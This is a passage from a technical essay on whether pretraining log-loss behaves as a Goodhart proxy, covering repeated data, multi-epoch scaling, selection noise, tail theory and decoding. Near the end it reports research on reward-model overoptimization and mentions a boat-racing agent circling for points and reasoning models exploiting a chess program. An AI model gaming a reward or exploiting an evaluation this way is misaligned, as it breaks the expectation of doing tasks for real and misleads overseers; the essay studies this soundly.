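The slopes that gradient descent follows also equal, on average, the slopes of the population loss, so Aitchison concludes that training with a small enough learning rate (the size of each step) finds a local optimum of the population loss. An update may well lower the loss on the documents that produced it, partly by storing their exact wording. But the model doesn't train on those documents again, so the recorded loss never reflects the gain from storing their wording. A lasting fall in the recorded loss has to come from something that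 also helps with unseen text.

This reasoning fails on a second pass. If the corpus includes a record of 1,000 fair coin flips, the entropy floor is 0.693 nats per flip. A model that had stored the record could reach zero loss on it the second time, but its expected loss on new flips would still be at least 0.693. Aitchison argues that the estimate has to be unbiased given the current weights, and after the first pass the weights already depend on the record, even though the record came from the data distribution.

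The argument holds only if the text contains no repeats and each batch is a fresh draw, so developers have to shuffle the corpus. If they fed in all the patents first, the early batch losses would estimate the loss only on patents. The small learning rate matters only for the claim about where training ends up, because the batch loss is an unbiased estimate at any learning rate.

The training loss on one batch is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the population loss. If the losses on single tokens were independent and had a standard deviation of 3 nats, the average over a batch of 130,000 tokens would typically differ from the population loss by about 0.008 nats. The real error is larger because losses on tokens from the same document are correlated. Averaging over many batches reduces this noise but includes losses from earlier, worse weights, which can make the training loss slightly higher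 than the held-out loss.

The two losses can also be close when both are high. A large network that had read only a thousand documents, once each, would predict badly, and its training loss would correctly be high too. Aitchison notes that if training starts from a model that has already overfitted, a short single-epoch run may leave it overfitted.

Aitchison directs his argument at Bayesian neural networks, which average over many possible explanations of a small dataset to avoid overconfidence. He argues that single-epoch training already optimises the same objective, so Bayesian networks should not reduce overfitting or improve calibration in that setting. He cites OpenAI's finding that the pretrained GPT-4 had well-calibrated next-token probabilities. The older, overconfident image classifiers were trained for many epochs on small datasets.

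### One epoch as a recipe

Training language models for a single epoch was unusual when *One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019) proposed it. By Komatsuzaki's count, OpenAI's first GPT had trained for 100 epochs and Google's BERT for 40. He argued that this repetition wasted compute, because the developers had built their own datasets and could have collected more text fairly cheaply.

He tested the idea on transformers with 18, 45 and 128 million parameters, using subsets of a standard benchmark corpus. One version of each model made ten passes over 45 million tokens, and the other made a single pass over 450 million, so both received 65,000 updates. For the 45-million-parameter model, the single-pass version matched the ten-pass version's best loss after only 20,000 updates, a speedup of 3.3 times. The speedup was the same for the largest model and 1.9 times for the smallest.

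The speedup shows the value of more varied text, which is separate from whether training loss is an unbiased estimate of held-out loss. It is more relevant that Komatsuzaki saw no overfitting in the single-epoch runs. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to discourage memorising, only slowed those runs down. He also noted that the average training loss over the most recent batches approximately equals the test loss, so a separate validation set is no longer crucial.

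These were small models, but *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reports that most earlier large language models had also trained for a single epoch. It notes that the 2022 Chinchilla study, on how to divide compute between model size and the amount of training text, used training loss to measure progress. Training loss was a reasonable substitute for held-out loss there because the models trained for a single epoch.

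### Repeats within a single pass

A developer may go through a corpus once and still show the model the same page many times, because people copy text all over the web. Suppose 2% of the tokens are in repeats the model has memorised, and its average loss on them would otherwise have been 2.5 nats. The loss on these tokens drops to almost zero, so the training loss falls by about 0.02 × 2.5 = 0.05 nats, with no gain on fresh text.

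Developers remove duplicates, but Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, point out that even aggressively cleaned corpora keep near-duplicates, paraphrased templates and pages with much the same content. To measure the harm from exact repeats, they trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on educational web text. In each run with repeats, 10% of the tokens came from copies of a smaller pool of documents, scattered at random through the training text. They kept that share fixed and changed the number of repeats by varying the size of the pool.

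Besides distorting the training loss, the repeats raised held-out loss. The increase was usually largest at an intermediate number of repeats, where held-out loss was 1.0 to 4.2% higher than in a run without repetition. For the smallest model, the worst case was a pool of about 50,000 tokens repeated about 1,400 times. For the largest, it was about 4.5 million tokens repeated about 155 times. Chudnovsky and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity gives up some fit to the wider distribution to fit the repeated set. They found a similar peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated data, so the peak need not depend on anything specific to transformers.

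At its worst point, the largest model only matched a run without repetition that used 67% of the compute. If the repeats had taught the model nothing, about a tenth of the compute would have been wasted, so memorising them seems to have done further harm. The 67% depends on a curve that the researchers fitted to only six runs, and they consider the peak itself a more robust finding. Even so, if the corpus contains enough copies, gradient descent evidently can lower training loss at the expense of held-out loss within what a developer would call a single epoch.

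### Mixtures that change

Developers also repeat some text on purpose. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report by the developers of a family of language models, describes sorting text into twenty bands by estimated quality and repeating the better bands more often. At every level of repetition the developers tested, this did better than keeping only the best text.

Upsampling a source, which means giving it extra weight in training, can make training loss differ from held-out loss even when the model memorises nothing. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 nats on encyclopaedia articles and 3.0 on other web pages. On held-out text with 10% encyclopaedia articles, its loss is 2.9. If the developer raises their share of the training batches to 30%, the training loss is 2.7. Both figures are correct, but they are averages over different mixes of text.

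The same thing happens when a developer changes the mixture late in training, such as by adding a large amount of mathematics. If half of each new batch is worked solutions on which the model already has a loss of 1.0, the recorded loss drops from 2.7 to 1.85 before the weights have changed. Each batch still gives an unbiased estimate of loss, but only on the mixture in use at that moment. To make the figures comparable, developers can measure held-out loss on each source separately. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) uses separate test sets for the sources in its corpus.

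### Several passes over the same text

Single-epoch training requires a lot of text, and the supply grows slowly. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year web text grows by about 3% while pretraining compute grows fourfold. A developer with more compute than new text can train a larger model, train on the same text again, or do both.

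Muennighoff and colleagues carried out the first large study of this choice for language models, with more than 400 runs and models of up to about 9 billion parameters. A few extra passes cost very little. One model with 8.7 billion parameters went through 44 billion tokens four times and finished with a held-out loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size that had read 178 billion tokens once. They summarised the value of repetition in a formula, where U is the number of unique tokens and r the number of passes after the first:

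effective tokens = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−r/15))]

By this formula, four passes are worth about as much as 3.7 passes of fresh text, sixteen are worth about 10.5, and no number of passes is worth more than 16. The formula implies that further repetition eventually becomes useless but never harmful, but in some of the paper's own runs, such as those with 44 passes, the held-out loss began to rise partway through training.

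In the same study, the researchers used only 100 million unique tokens and cut held-out loss by more than half by training much larger models for many epochs, though this took about 7,000 times the compute of the standard single-epoch recipe. Training for a single epoch gives an accurate loss figure, but when text is scarce it can produce a much worse model than the text allows.

More recent work by Chai and Xiong describes the harmful range better by comparing repeated runs directly with runs on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs in runs with 300. About a quarter of the repeated runs that had a suitable comparison ended with a higher held-out loss than a single pass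 over the same text, so the later epochs had, on balance, made the model worse.

The order of the repeats also affects held-out loss. When Chai and Xiong repeated one portion of the corpus several times before moving to the next, held-out loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte, with the same number of repeats.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, treat repeated tokens as useful but add a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is:

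P × r × (number of parameters / U)

Here P is a constant that they fit to the results. Doubling the model or halving the unique text doubles the penalty, because a larger network has more room to store each token. In their more detailed fits, each further epoch does more damage than the one before. To test the detailed law against the older formula, they used each to choose a model size and number of epochs for 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute, then trained both models. The model chosen with the older formula had 950 million parameters and reached a perplexity of 19.34 after seven epochs. The one chosen with the new law had 2.2 billion parameters and reached 17.73 after three epochs, a reduction in loss of about 0.09 nats.

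In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained a model with 85 million parameters on between 10 and 100 million tokens of web text. The held-out loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while the training loss kept falling. With the corpus fixed at 100 million tokens, the best number of epochs fell from 21 to 6 as the models grew from 11 to 680 million parameters. Chai and Xiong found the same trend, with the best number falling from about 15 epochs at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion.

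Yang and colleagues then looked at how much of the late rise comes from accidents of the individual model. Models trained on the same text from different random starting values make partly different errors. An ensemble averages the models' raw scores, so these separate errors tend to cancel, while errors that all the models share because they saw the same text remain. For E models, the simplified mathematical model that Yang and colleagues analyse has this form:

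loss of the ensemble = shared error + (individual error − shared error) / E

In their experiments with 20 million tokens, the part of the loss that averaging models could remove stayed nearly constant for about the first six epochs and had grown roughly tenfold by the fortieth. The loss of an ensemble therefore reached its minimum later and rose less afterward. An ensemble of four models also had a held-out loss 0.16 nats lower than a single model twice as wide, for the same training compute. This suggests that much of late overfitting is specific to each model, though the theory covers a much simpler kind of learner, and the researchers describe its agreement with language models as qualitative.

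They used a constant learning rate and did not use weight decay, a common technique that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so their turning points apply to training with little protection against overfitting. Lovelace and colleagues found that weight decay at ten times the usual strength reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70%. Kim and colleagues, working with 200 million tokens, needed more than 30 times the usual strength for their largest models. At the usual strength, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. After they tuned the weight decay, the loss fell steadily as the models grew.

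Kim and colleagues estimated the lowest loss that each recipe could reach with unlimited compute. It was 3.75 nats for the standard recipe, 3.43 with tuned weight decay and 3.17 with ensembles as well. The last two figures are extrapolations from fitted curves, but the improvement also appeared in the models they trained. On three sets of questions, mostly about science and everyday physical reasoning, their best ensemble did about 9% better than their best model without the stronger weight decay. They had chosen the recipes by held-out loss before running these tests, and the lower loss went with better answers here.

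There is little public evidence of how much developers of current large models repeat their training text. Muennighoff and colleagues mention Galactica, an earlier 120-billion-parameter model whose held-out loss fell throughout 4.25 epochs of training. *Olmo 3* documents deliberate repetition of the better text. Lovelace and colleagues say that repetition over several epochs is already widespread, and that giving selected sources extra weight is part of a trend among leading developers. Strict single-epoch training thus seems to be an idealisation for at least some current models. The experiments suggest that a few well-spaced passes do little harm to held-out loss, but the studies that measured how much repetition is harmful used small models and far less than a trillion unique tokens, so they don't establish where repetition becomes harmful for a large model trained on many trillions.

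### Held-out text as a check

Overfitting matches Manheim and Garrabrant's description of extremal Goodhart, and Garrabrant's earlier post classes many cases of overfitting that way. In Yang and colleagues' runs, training loss was a good guide to held-out loss for the first several epochs, and then the two moved in opposite directions. Garrabrant suggests regularisation, which includes weight decay, as a remedy.

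This kind of extremal failure is unusually easy to detect. Held-out loss stays unbiased through any number of epochs as long as the held-out text never influences the weights, so a developer who plots it alongside training loss can see the gap open. Muennighoff and colleagues reported held-out loss for this reason. The developer can then stop training near the minimum held-out loss or go back to an earlier copy of the weights, although picking the best of many copies introduces a small bias. A low held-out loss doesn't rule out other problems from long training, such as a model that responds badly to later fine-tuning.

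The check fails if held-out text has leaked into the corpus. If the model has memorised 2% of the held-out tokens and its loss on them would otherwise have been 2.5 nats, the held-out loss is 0.05 nats too low. The training loss may be too low by a similar amount, so the two can agree while both are wrong. Chudnovsky and colleagues kept their held-out documents out of all the training text, including the repeated pools. Chai and Xiong removed every stretch of training text that exactly matched test text. Exact matching can still miss a news article that another site has reposted with small changes. Text written after the developers collected the corpus is safer, but it may quote older pages, and its topics may differ enough to change the loss even without memorisation.

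## Does choosing the lowest loss also choose noise?

Even clean held-out text is only a sample, so the loss measured on it is slightly too high or too low for every model. A developer who trains many models and keeps the one with the lowest held-out loss will tend to keep one whose error was in its favour. This is regressional Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant write as:

M = G + noise

They regard it as the most fundamental of the four variants, because no inexact metric can avoid it.

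Suppose that the goal has a variance of 1 among the candidate models and the noise has a variance of 0.25, and that both are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. The measured scores then have a variance of 1.25, and the goal accounts for 80% of it. A candidate that scores 3 has an expected goal value of 2.4, with noise accounting for the other 0.6, and one that scores 4 has an expected goal value of 3.2. The developer is still right to choose the candidate with the higher score, but should expect its goal value to be lower than its score.

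The factor of 0.8 changes if the noise is correlated with the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the expected goal among candidates above a high bar approaches (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times the bar, where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the noise and c is their covariance. In the example, a covariance of 0.2 lowers the factor to 0.73 and a covariance of −0.2 raises it to 0.94. As long as the goal varies more than the noise, a higher bar keeps raising the expected goal.

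### The winner's curse

If the goal is a low population loss, the noise is the sampling error of the held-out loss. For example, if the loss per token has a standard deviation of 3 nats, the average over 10 million independent held-out tokens has a standard error of 3/√10,000,000, or about 0.001 nats. Suppose a developer trains 100 models with the same population loss and measures each on its own sample of this size. The lowest of 100 normal errors is on average 2.5 standard errors below zero, so the model with the lowest measured loss looks about 0.0025 nats better than it is. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the value of the prize.

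This error is small. In Lovelace and colleagues' test, the better choice of model size and number of epochs lowered the loss by about 0.09 nats, or 36 times this error.

As with training batches, the real error is larger because losses on tokens from the same document are correlated. If each document has 1,000 tokens and the losses on any two of them have a correlation of just 0.02, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + 999 × 0.02, or about 21. The standard error rises to 0.0043 nats, and the best of 100 equal models looks about 0.011 nats too good. (These figures are also only illustrative.)

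However, developers usually measure all their candidates on the same held-out text. If that text is easy, every model benefits, and the shared error cancels when they compare the models. With a correlation of 0.95 between the errors of different models, the winner's advantage from noise over the average candidate shrinks to about 22% of what it would be on separate samples. Developers can remove the bias by measuring the winner again on fresh text, or reduce it tenfold by using a hundred times as much text from the start.

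Luck also enters through the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training text. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, trained a language model with 33 million parameters 1,024 times, each time drawing six settings at random, including the learning rate and the strength of weight decay. If F(y) is the chance that one run ends with a loss of y or less, the chance that the best of k runs does so is:

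1 − (1 − F(y))^k

In the earlier illustration, a single model has a 2.3% chance of looking at least two standard errors too good. With 100 such models measured on separate samples, there is a 90% chance that at least one does.

If a lucky seed leads to weights with a lower population loss, a developer who keeps those weights gets a better model. But a developer who keeps only the training settings and trains again, perhaps at a larger size, has to draw a new seed and loses the advantage. The winner's curse is therefore worse for choosing settings than for choosing a finished model.

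Strong selection can also remove noise. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) used models of 4 to 34 million parameters to fit scaling laws, which are formulas that predict loss from model size and the amount of training text. They tested the predictions on models of up to 268 million parameters. With only 4 random configurations to choose from at each size, they could see no law. With 16 they still couldn't estimate one reliably, with 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Badly tuned runs had hidden the pattern, and picking the lowest loss from a larger pool excluded them.

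The same researchers repeated the fit on independent sets of 128 runs and extended each curve far beyond the sizes they had trained. The curves agreed near the data but gave very different values for the loss that a model would eventually approach. A developer who picked the design with the lowest extrapolated loss would therefore be choosing mostly on noise in the estimates.

This affected their comparison of two transformer designs, which put the normalisation layers (steps that keep the numbers inside the network in a steady range) either before or after each main operation. The "before" design did better at the sizes they trained. When they fitted a separate eventual loss for each design, the "after" design appeared to overtake it at some larger size, but with one shared value it never did. They preferred the "before" design, partly because the fitted curves are most reliable near the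 data.

### When the goal is usefulness

Usefulness is harder to assess because, as in the star-graph example, two models with the same loss can differ in what they can do. We can put loss and usefulness on a common scale and use the variance of 0.25 from the first example to describe the mismatch between them. A larger held-out sample gives a more precise measurement of the loss but doesn't change the mismatch, which is a property of the models, so the factor stays at 0.8. To reduce the mismatch, the developer has to test the models on the tasks that matter.

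Early evidence of such a mismatch came from *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), which made three comparisons between models with equal pretraining loss. Models trained for longer after the loss had levelled off tended to do better on later tasks. Models trained by standard algorithms did better than adversarially trained ones, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The models in the first two comparisons also had the same architecture. The paper's explanation is that training algorithms have an implicit bias towards some of the many weight settings with the same loss, and that standard training happens to favour ones that transfer well. The differences were clearest when the loss was close to its minimum.

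Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, measured the mismatch on a larger scale. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three web corpora and fitted a curve relating loss to the share of test questions answered wrongly:

error = ε − k × exp(−γ × loss)

The constants ε, k and γ were fitted to results from models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, then used to predict the results of models with 6.9 billion. For the average over 17 tasks, the predictions were off by 0.05% to 2.94% of the true error rate, depending on the corpus. For four single tasks, they were off by 2% to 82%. The largest misses were on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday description.

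Averaging helps because a model may do worse than its loss predicts on one task and better on another. If the deviations on 17 tasks were independent and equally large, averaging would shrink them about fourfold. The 0.05% figure is probably also partly luck, since it rose to 10.64% when the researchers left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit.

The 17 tasks were also a favourable selection. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 and kept those on which at least one of their models with 154 million parameters beat chance by ten percentage points. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined all 46 and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the other 28, the results were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, or at some point got worse as the loss fell.

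They also found that which of two training corpora looks better can depend on the held-out text used to measure loss. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages, models trained on the RedPajama corpus did better than models trained on C4 when both had the same loss on held-out web text. When the researchers matched the models by loss on computer code instead, the C4 models did better. A developer who judges corpora by loss therefore has to choose which text to measure it on, and log-loss provides no basis for that choice.

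It is easy to read too much into the 39% figure. On 29 of the 46 tasks, none of the models with 154 million parameters had reached the ten-point threshold, and models that are mostly guessing will produce noisy results whatever their loss. A curve can also be irregular without results scattering around it. If every model suddenly becomes able to do a task at a loss of 2.4 nats, performance is hard to forecast from weaker models, but the model with the lower loss is still at least as good. Only the noisy and trendless tasks clearly show the mismatch between loss and performance that regressional Goodhart requires. Lourie, Hu and Cho also point out that one study can find a clean trend on a task where another finds an irregular one. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models seemed to show no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range.

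In their 2026 work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues are more optimistic about models trained on the same data. Citing a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, they say that models with equal loss and the same pretraining data have similar capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture, settings or tokeniser. They mostly assume this, but they checked it on a few tasks easy enough for small models, such as grade-school science questions. Models of both transformer designs fell on the same line relating loss to accuracy. They add that changing the data breaks this correspondence.

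This conflicts with the 2022 finding that larger models did better at equal loss. The earlier differences were clearest near the minimum loss, which may explain part of the conflict. The 2026 check also covered only very small models, so it cannot rule out differences in large ones. The mismatch between loss and usefulness, then, seems modest when a developer compares architectures on one corpus, but is likely to be much larger when the developer compares corpora.

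### Why the tails matter

The factor of 0.8 depended on normal distributions, in which extreme values are very rare. They are much more common in heavy-tailed distributions. Wealth, unlike height, has a heavy tail, so a room's average wealth can depend largely on one person.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also study what happens to the goal as the bar on the score rises. They call the difference M − G the discrepancy, and show that the answer depends mainly on whether the goal or the discrepancy has the heavier tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the analysis to cases in which the two are related. Some of the results are:

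| Goal | Discrepancy | As selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The expected goal keeps rising, while its correlation with the score slowly fades |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | The expected goal levels off below 1 |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law (heavy tail) | The expected goal rises, then falls back to 0.5 |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | The correlation approaches one |
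| Power law | Power law with a much heavier tail | The correlation turns negative |
| Exponential | Power law, larger where the goal is low | The expected goal falls to zero, its minimum |

In the third row, selection eventually gives no benefit. Suppose the bar is at 4 and the chance of a discrepancy of size x falls off as x^(−3.5). A candidate with a goal of 1 needs a discrepancy of at least 3 to pass, and a candidate with a goal of 0 needs at least 4. Under a power law, the average overshoot among passing candidates is proportional to the discrepancy they needed. On average, the better candidate overshoots by 2 and scores 6, while the worse one overshoots by 2.67 and scores 6.67. Among candidates that pass, a higher score therefore points to a worse candidate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a strong Goodhart's law because the correlation is negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi classify it as weak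 because the expected goal returns to its ordinary average rather than falling to its minimum.

When the discrepancy is heavy-tailed, a high correlation across all candidates gives little protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, if the goal and the score have a correlation of 0.9, keeping fewer than the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive. This is a rough rule. In one of their examples, where the goal and the discrepancy both follow power laws, the harm began only when they kept fewer than about one candidate in four million.

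The last row shows that comparing tails is not always enough. In that case, the discrepancy tends to be largest for the worst candidates, and the expected goal falls in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the bar and b is larger for lighter tails, so a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance for every value of the goal, but has heavier tails for worse values. The expected goal then falls without limit.

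### Which tails does log-loss have?

For population loss, the dangerous side of the discrepancy is light-tailed. A developer looking for a low loss can be fooled only by samples on which a model looks too good, and no token can have a loss below zero. A sample can contain one token with an enormous loss, which makes a model look far too bad, but no single token can make it look far too good. For n independent tokens, a standard inequality for non-negative quantities gives:

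P(held-out loss is at least t too low) ≤ exp(−n t² / (2 × average squared token loss))

With an average loss of 2.5 nats, a standard deviation of 3 and 10 million tokens, the chance that the held-out loss is 0.01 nats too low is below one in a hundred trillion. Correlation between tokens weakens this bound, because the effective sample size is then closer to the number of documents, but the tail remains light. The population loss also can't fall below the entropy floor. When the goal is bounded and the noise is roughly normal, stricter selection moves the expected value of the goal towards the best available, so selecting on a noisy loss is at worst benign.

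The 1,024 runs by Lourie, He and Cho are consistent with this. Among the better runs, the distribution of losses matched a curve with a definite best value plus normal noise. They tested directly whether the noise was normal by retraining eight configurations 128 times each, but only for an image classifier. The language-model evidence comes from one small model.

We know much less about how usefulness is distributed. A tail describes rare cases, so measuring it would take far more models than the 104 that Gadre and colleagues had. Whether the tail is heavy also depends on how we measure usefulness. Accuracy on a test lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot have a heavy tail, but the harm from a bad answer in a hospital or a power station has no such limit. It is also unclear which models the distribution should cover. A developer may choose among a few hundred finished models, but gradient descent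 in effect chooses among all possible settings of the weights, almost none of which predict text well. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say they don't know which distribution over weights would best describe a network after heavy optimisation.

Maier and colleagues expect the strong form of Goodhart's law by default, partly because nobody has a formula for the true goal. To avoid the strong form, the discrepancy must have a thinner tail than the goal, and they argue that nobody can measure the discrepancy's tail without such a formula. They consider a tail that thin unlikely for general-purpose systems, because the discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions that the training objective leaves unconstrained. Since nobody can tell in advance where further optimisation becomes harmful, they call for limiting it, for instance by stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity.

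They say the same reasoning applies to the gap between the loss on a sample and the loss on the population. It is unconvincing there because a developer can measure both losses with fresh text, and the harmful tail is light for the reason just given.

When the goal is usefulness, Maier and colleagues are right that a good correlation so far doesn't guarantee a good result under stronger optimisation. But not knowing the tail of the discrepancy is a reason for uncertainty, and they need a further argument to make the strong form the default. Their argument from many unconstrained dimensions is compatible with either a light or a heavy tail. If the discrepancy is the sum of many small, independent mismatches, it will be close to normal and its tail will be light. The tail will be heavy if a few mismatches can become enormous or if one cause moves many of them together. Maier and colleagues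 acknowledge that the mathematical results cover only specific families of distributions, and they don't show that log-loss belongs to one of the harmful ones. Their examples of a proxy failing are a boat-racing agent that circles to collect points and reasoning models that exploit flaws in a chess program. Neither failure came from minimising log-loss on fixed text.

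## Does a very low loss stop meaning a better model?

Selecting on noise usually leaves a developer with a good model that is slightly worse than it looked. Extremal Goodhart can do more harm, because beyond some point models could get worse as the loss falls further.

Log-loss depends on both a model and a text, so changing either one can lower it. In pretraining, the text stays fixed while gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the loss. After training, a program can instead keep the weights fixed and search for the text that the model gives the highest probability.

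A search over models can't overshoot the matching goal, because only the data distribution reaches the entropy floor. A model just above the floor must also be close to the data distribution. If its excess loss on a whole text is k nats, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits its error about the probability of any property a text might have:

error ≤ √(k/2)

If k = 0.02, the model's probability that a text mentions Paris is within 0.1 of the true probability. But k is the excess loss summed over the whole text. An excess of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over 1,000 tokens, and at k = 20 the inequality allows any error at all. Real models may well be in this position, so the floor rules out a false optimum, but a model that hasn't reached the floor can still make particular errors.

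### Searching for the most probable text

A search for the most probable text can go wrong even with a perfect model. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and every text in the data distribution is a record of 100 flips. The most probable record is all heads, with a probability of about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any one record with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, at about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such records and only one with all heads. Roughly 97% of real records have between 50 and 70 heads, and the all-heads record that the search returns practically never occurs.

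The loss on the all-heads record is 0.511 nats per flip, well below the entropy floor of 0.673. The floor applies to the average loss over texts drawn from the data distribution, so the loss on a hand-picked text can fall below it.

Machine translation provided an early demonstration. Translation systems usually rely on beam search, which extends a fixed number of partial translations in parallel and drops the rest, so it can miss the most probable translation. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built a search that always finds it. Adding a token never raises a translation's probability, so their program could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

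They ran exact search on 2,169 English–German test sentences. For 51.8% of them, the most probable translation was empty. The BLEU score was 30.3 with a beam of ten and 2.1 with exact search. Beam search had missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and these misses kept its output usable. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows a milder form of the same trend. Quality peaked at a beam of ten, then fell as wider beams produced shorter translations.

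Stahlberg and Byrne blame the model for a bias towards short translations, but an error that barely changes the log-loss can cause this bias. If a model gives each token of a good 40-token translation a probability of 0.75, the whole translation has a probability of about one in 100,000. An empty translation with a probability of one in 10,000 is ten times as probable, so exact search prefers it, yet this error adds only about 0.0001 nats per sentence to the loss. When Stahlberg and Byrne restricted the search to translations as long as the human reference, on about half of the test set, exact search scored 37.9 and ordinary beam search 37.0. This suggests that high probability was still a good guide to quality among translations of the right length.

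Open-ended writing fails in a different way. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter OpenAI model, continue passages from web pages. With beam search, it fell into loops, such as repeating the name of a Mexican university. The model assigned the looping text a higher probability than text people had written. For the vast majority of phrases they tested, each repetition made the next one more probable. That may be the right prediction, since a page that has repeated a phrase five times often keeps repeating it.

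Drawing each token at random from the model's probabilities avoids the search, but it produced incoherent text. Holtzman and colleagues blame an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens whose probabilities are each low but add up to too much. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) traces the tail to the softmax function, which gives every token a probability above zero. Putting 0.5% of the probability at each step on unsuitable tokens raises the loss by only about 0.005 nats per token, but a text of a few hundred tokens will probably contain at least one unsuitable token.

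Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson et al., 2023) later gave a theoretical reason why such cut-offs work. Discarding tokens below a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero true probability of coming next.

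These failures are evidence against using the probability a model assigns to a text as a measure of the text's quality. In each case, only the method of producing text changed and the model stayed the same, so the failures aren't evidence that a lower pretraining loss makes a model worse.

### Searching for a high reward

When developers train a language model to score highly on a reward model, the training changes both the language model's weights and the text being scored, and it pushes that text toward higher scores.

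Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimising against a proxy goes wrong. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human judge and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled which answer was better in each of 100,000 pairs. They used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy while tracking both the proxy's score and the gold reward.

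They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning updates the language model's weights to raise the proxy score. They measured optimisation by the KL divergence of the optimised model from the starting model (not from the data distribution, as in excess loss). For best-of-n, this is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

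With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept going up. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores fitted these formulas:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score, 1.0, at d = 2, which takes about 150 answers. With 60,000 answers, the score falls to about 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 answers before they tested it at 60,000, so the formula's agreement with the later results was a real prediction.

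Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and more training comparisons also helped. The language model's size mattered surprisingly little. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A penalty for moving away from the starting model affected the gold score much as stopping early did, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

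They tentatively match the formulas to Manheim and Garrabrant's variants. They associate α with regressional Goodhart, since part of the optimisation goes into selecting noise. If the goal is normally distributed and the noise is either normally distributed or tightly bounded, this alone would slow the rise in the gold score but never reverse it. They attribute the fall, and so most of β, to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then reward answers far longer than any in its training data. They expect causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data, and they think their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart.

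The match is only approximate. In an online discussion, one reader doubted that Goodhart effects separate so neatly. Leo Gao replied that part of the regressional effect can be separated cleanly but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry". The fall could also come from heavy-tailed noise, which the regressional calculation excludes.

A reward model also learns by prediction on a fixed set of examples, and it may predict those examples well. Its scores become less reliable when another optimiser produces new text to raise them, because that text becomes less like the examples the reward model learned from. In pretraining, gradient descent can't choose which text the loss function scores, so lowering the loss doesn't move the text away from the data distribution.

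### Rare contexts

Even when the text is fixed, a model with a low loss can still make a large error in a context that seldom occurs. For example, if one token in a million comes in a context where the next token is certain, and the model gives it a probability of only 0.7%, the excess loss on that token is about 5 nats, but this adds only 0.000005 nats to the average. The average loss on a held-out sample of 10 million independent tokens has a standard error of about 0.001 nats, which is far too large to reveal such a small difference.

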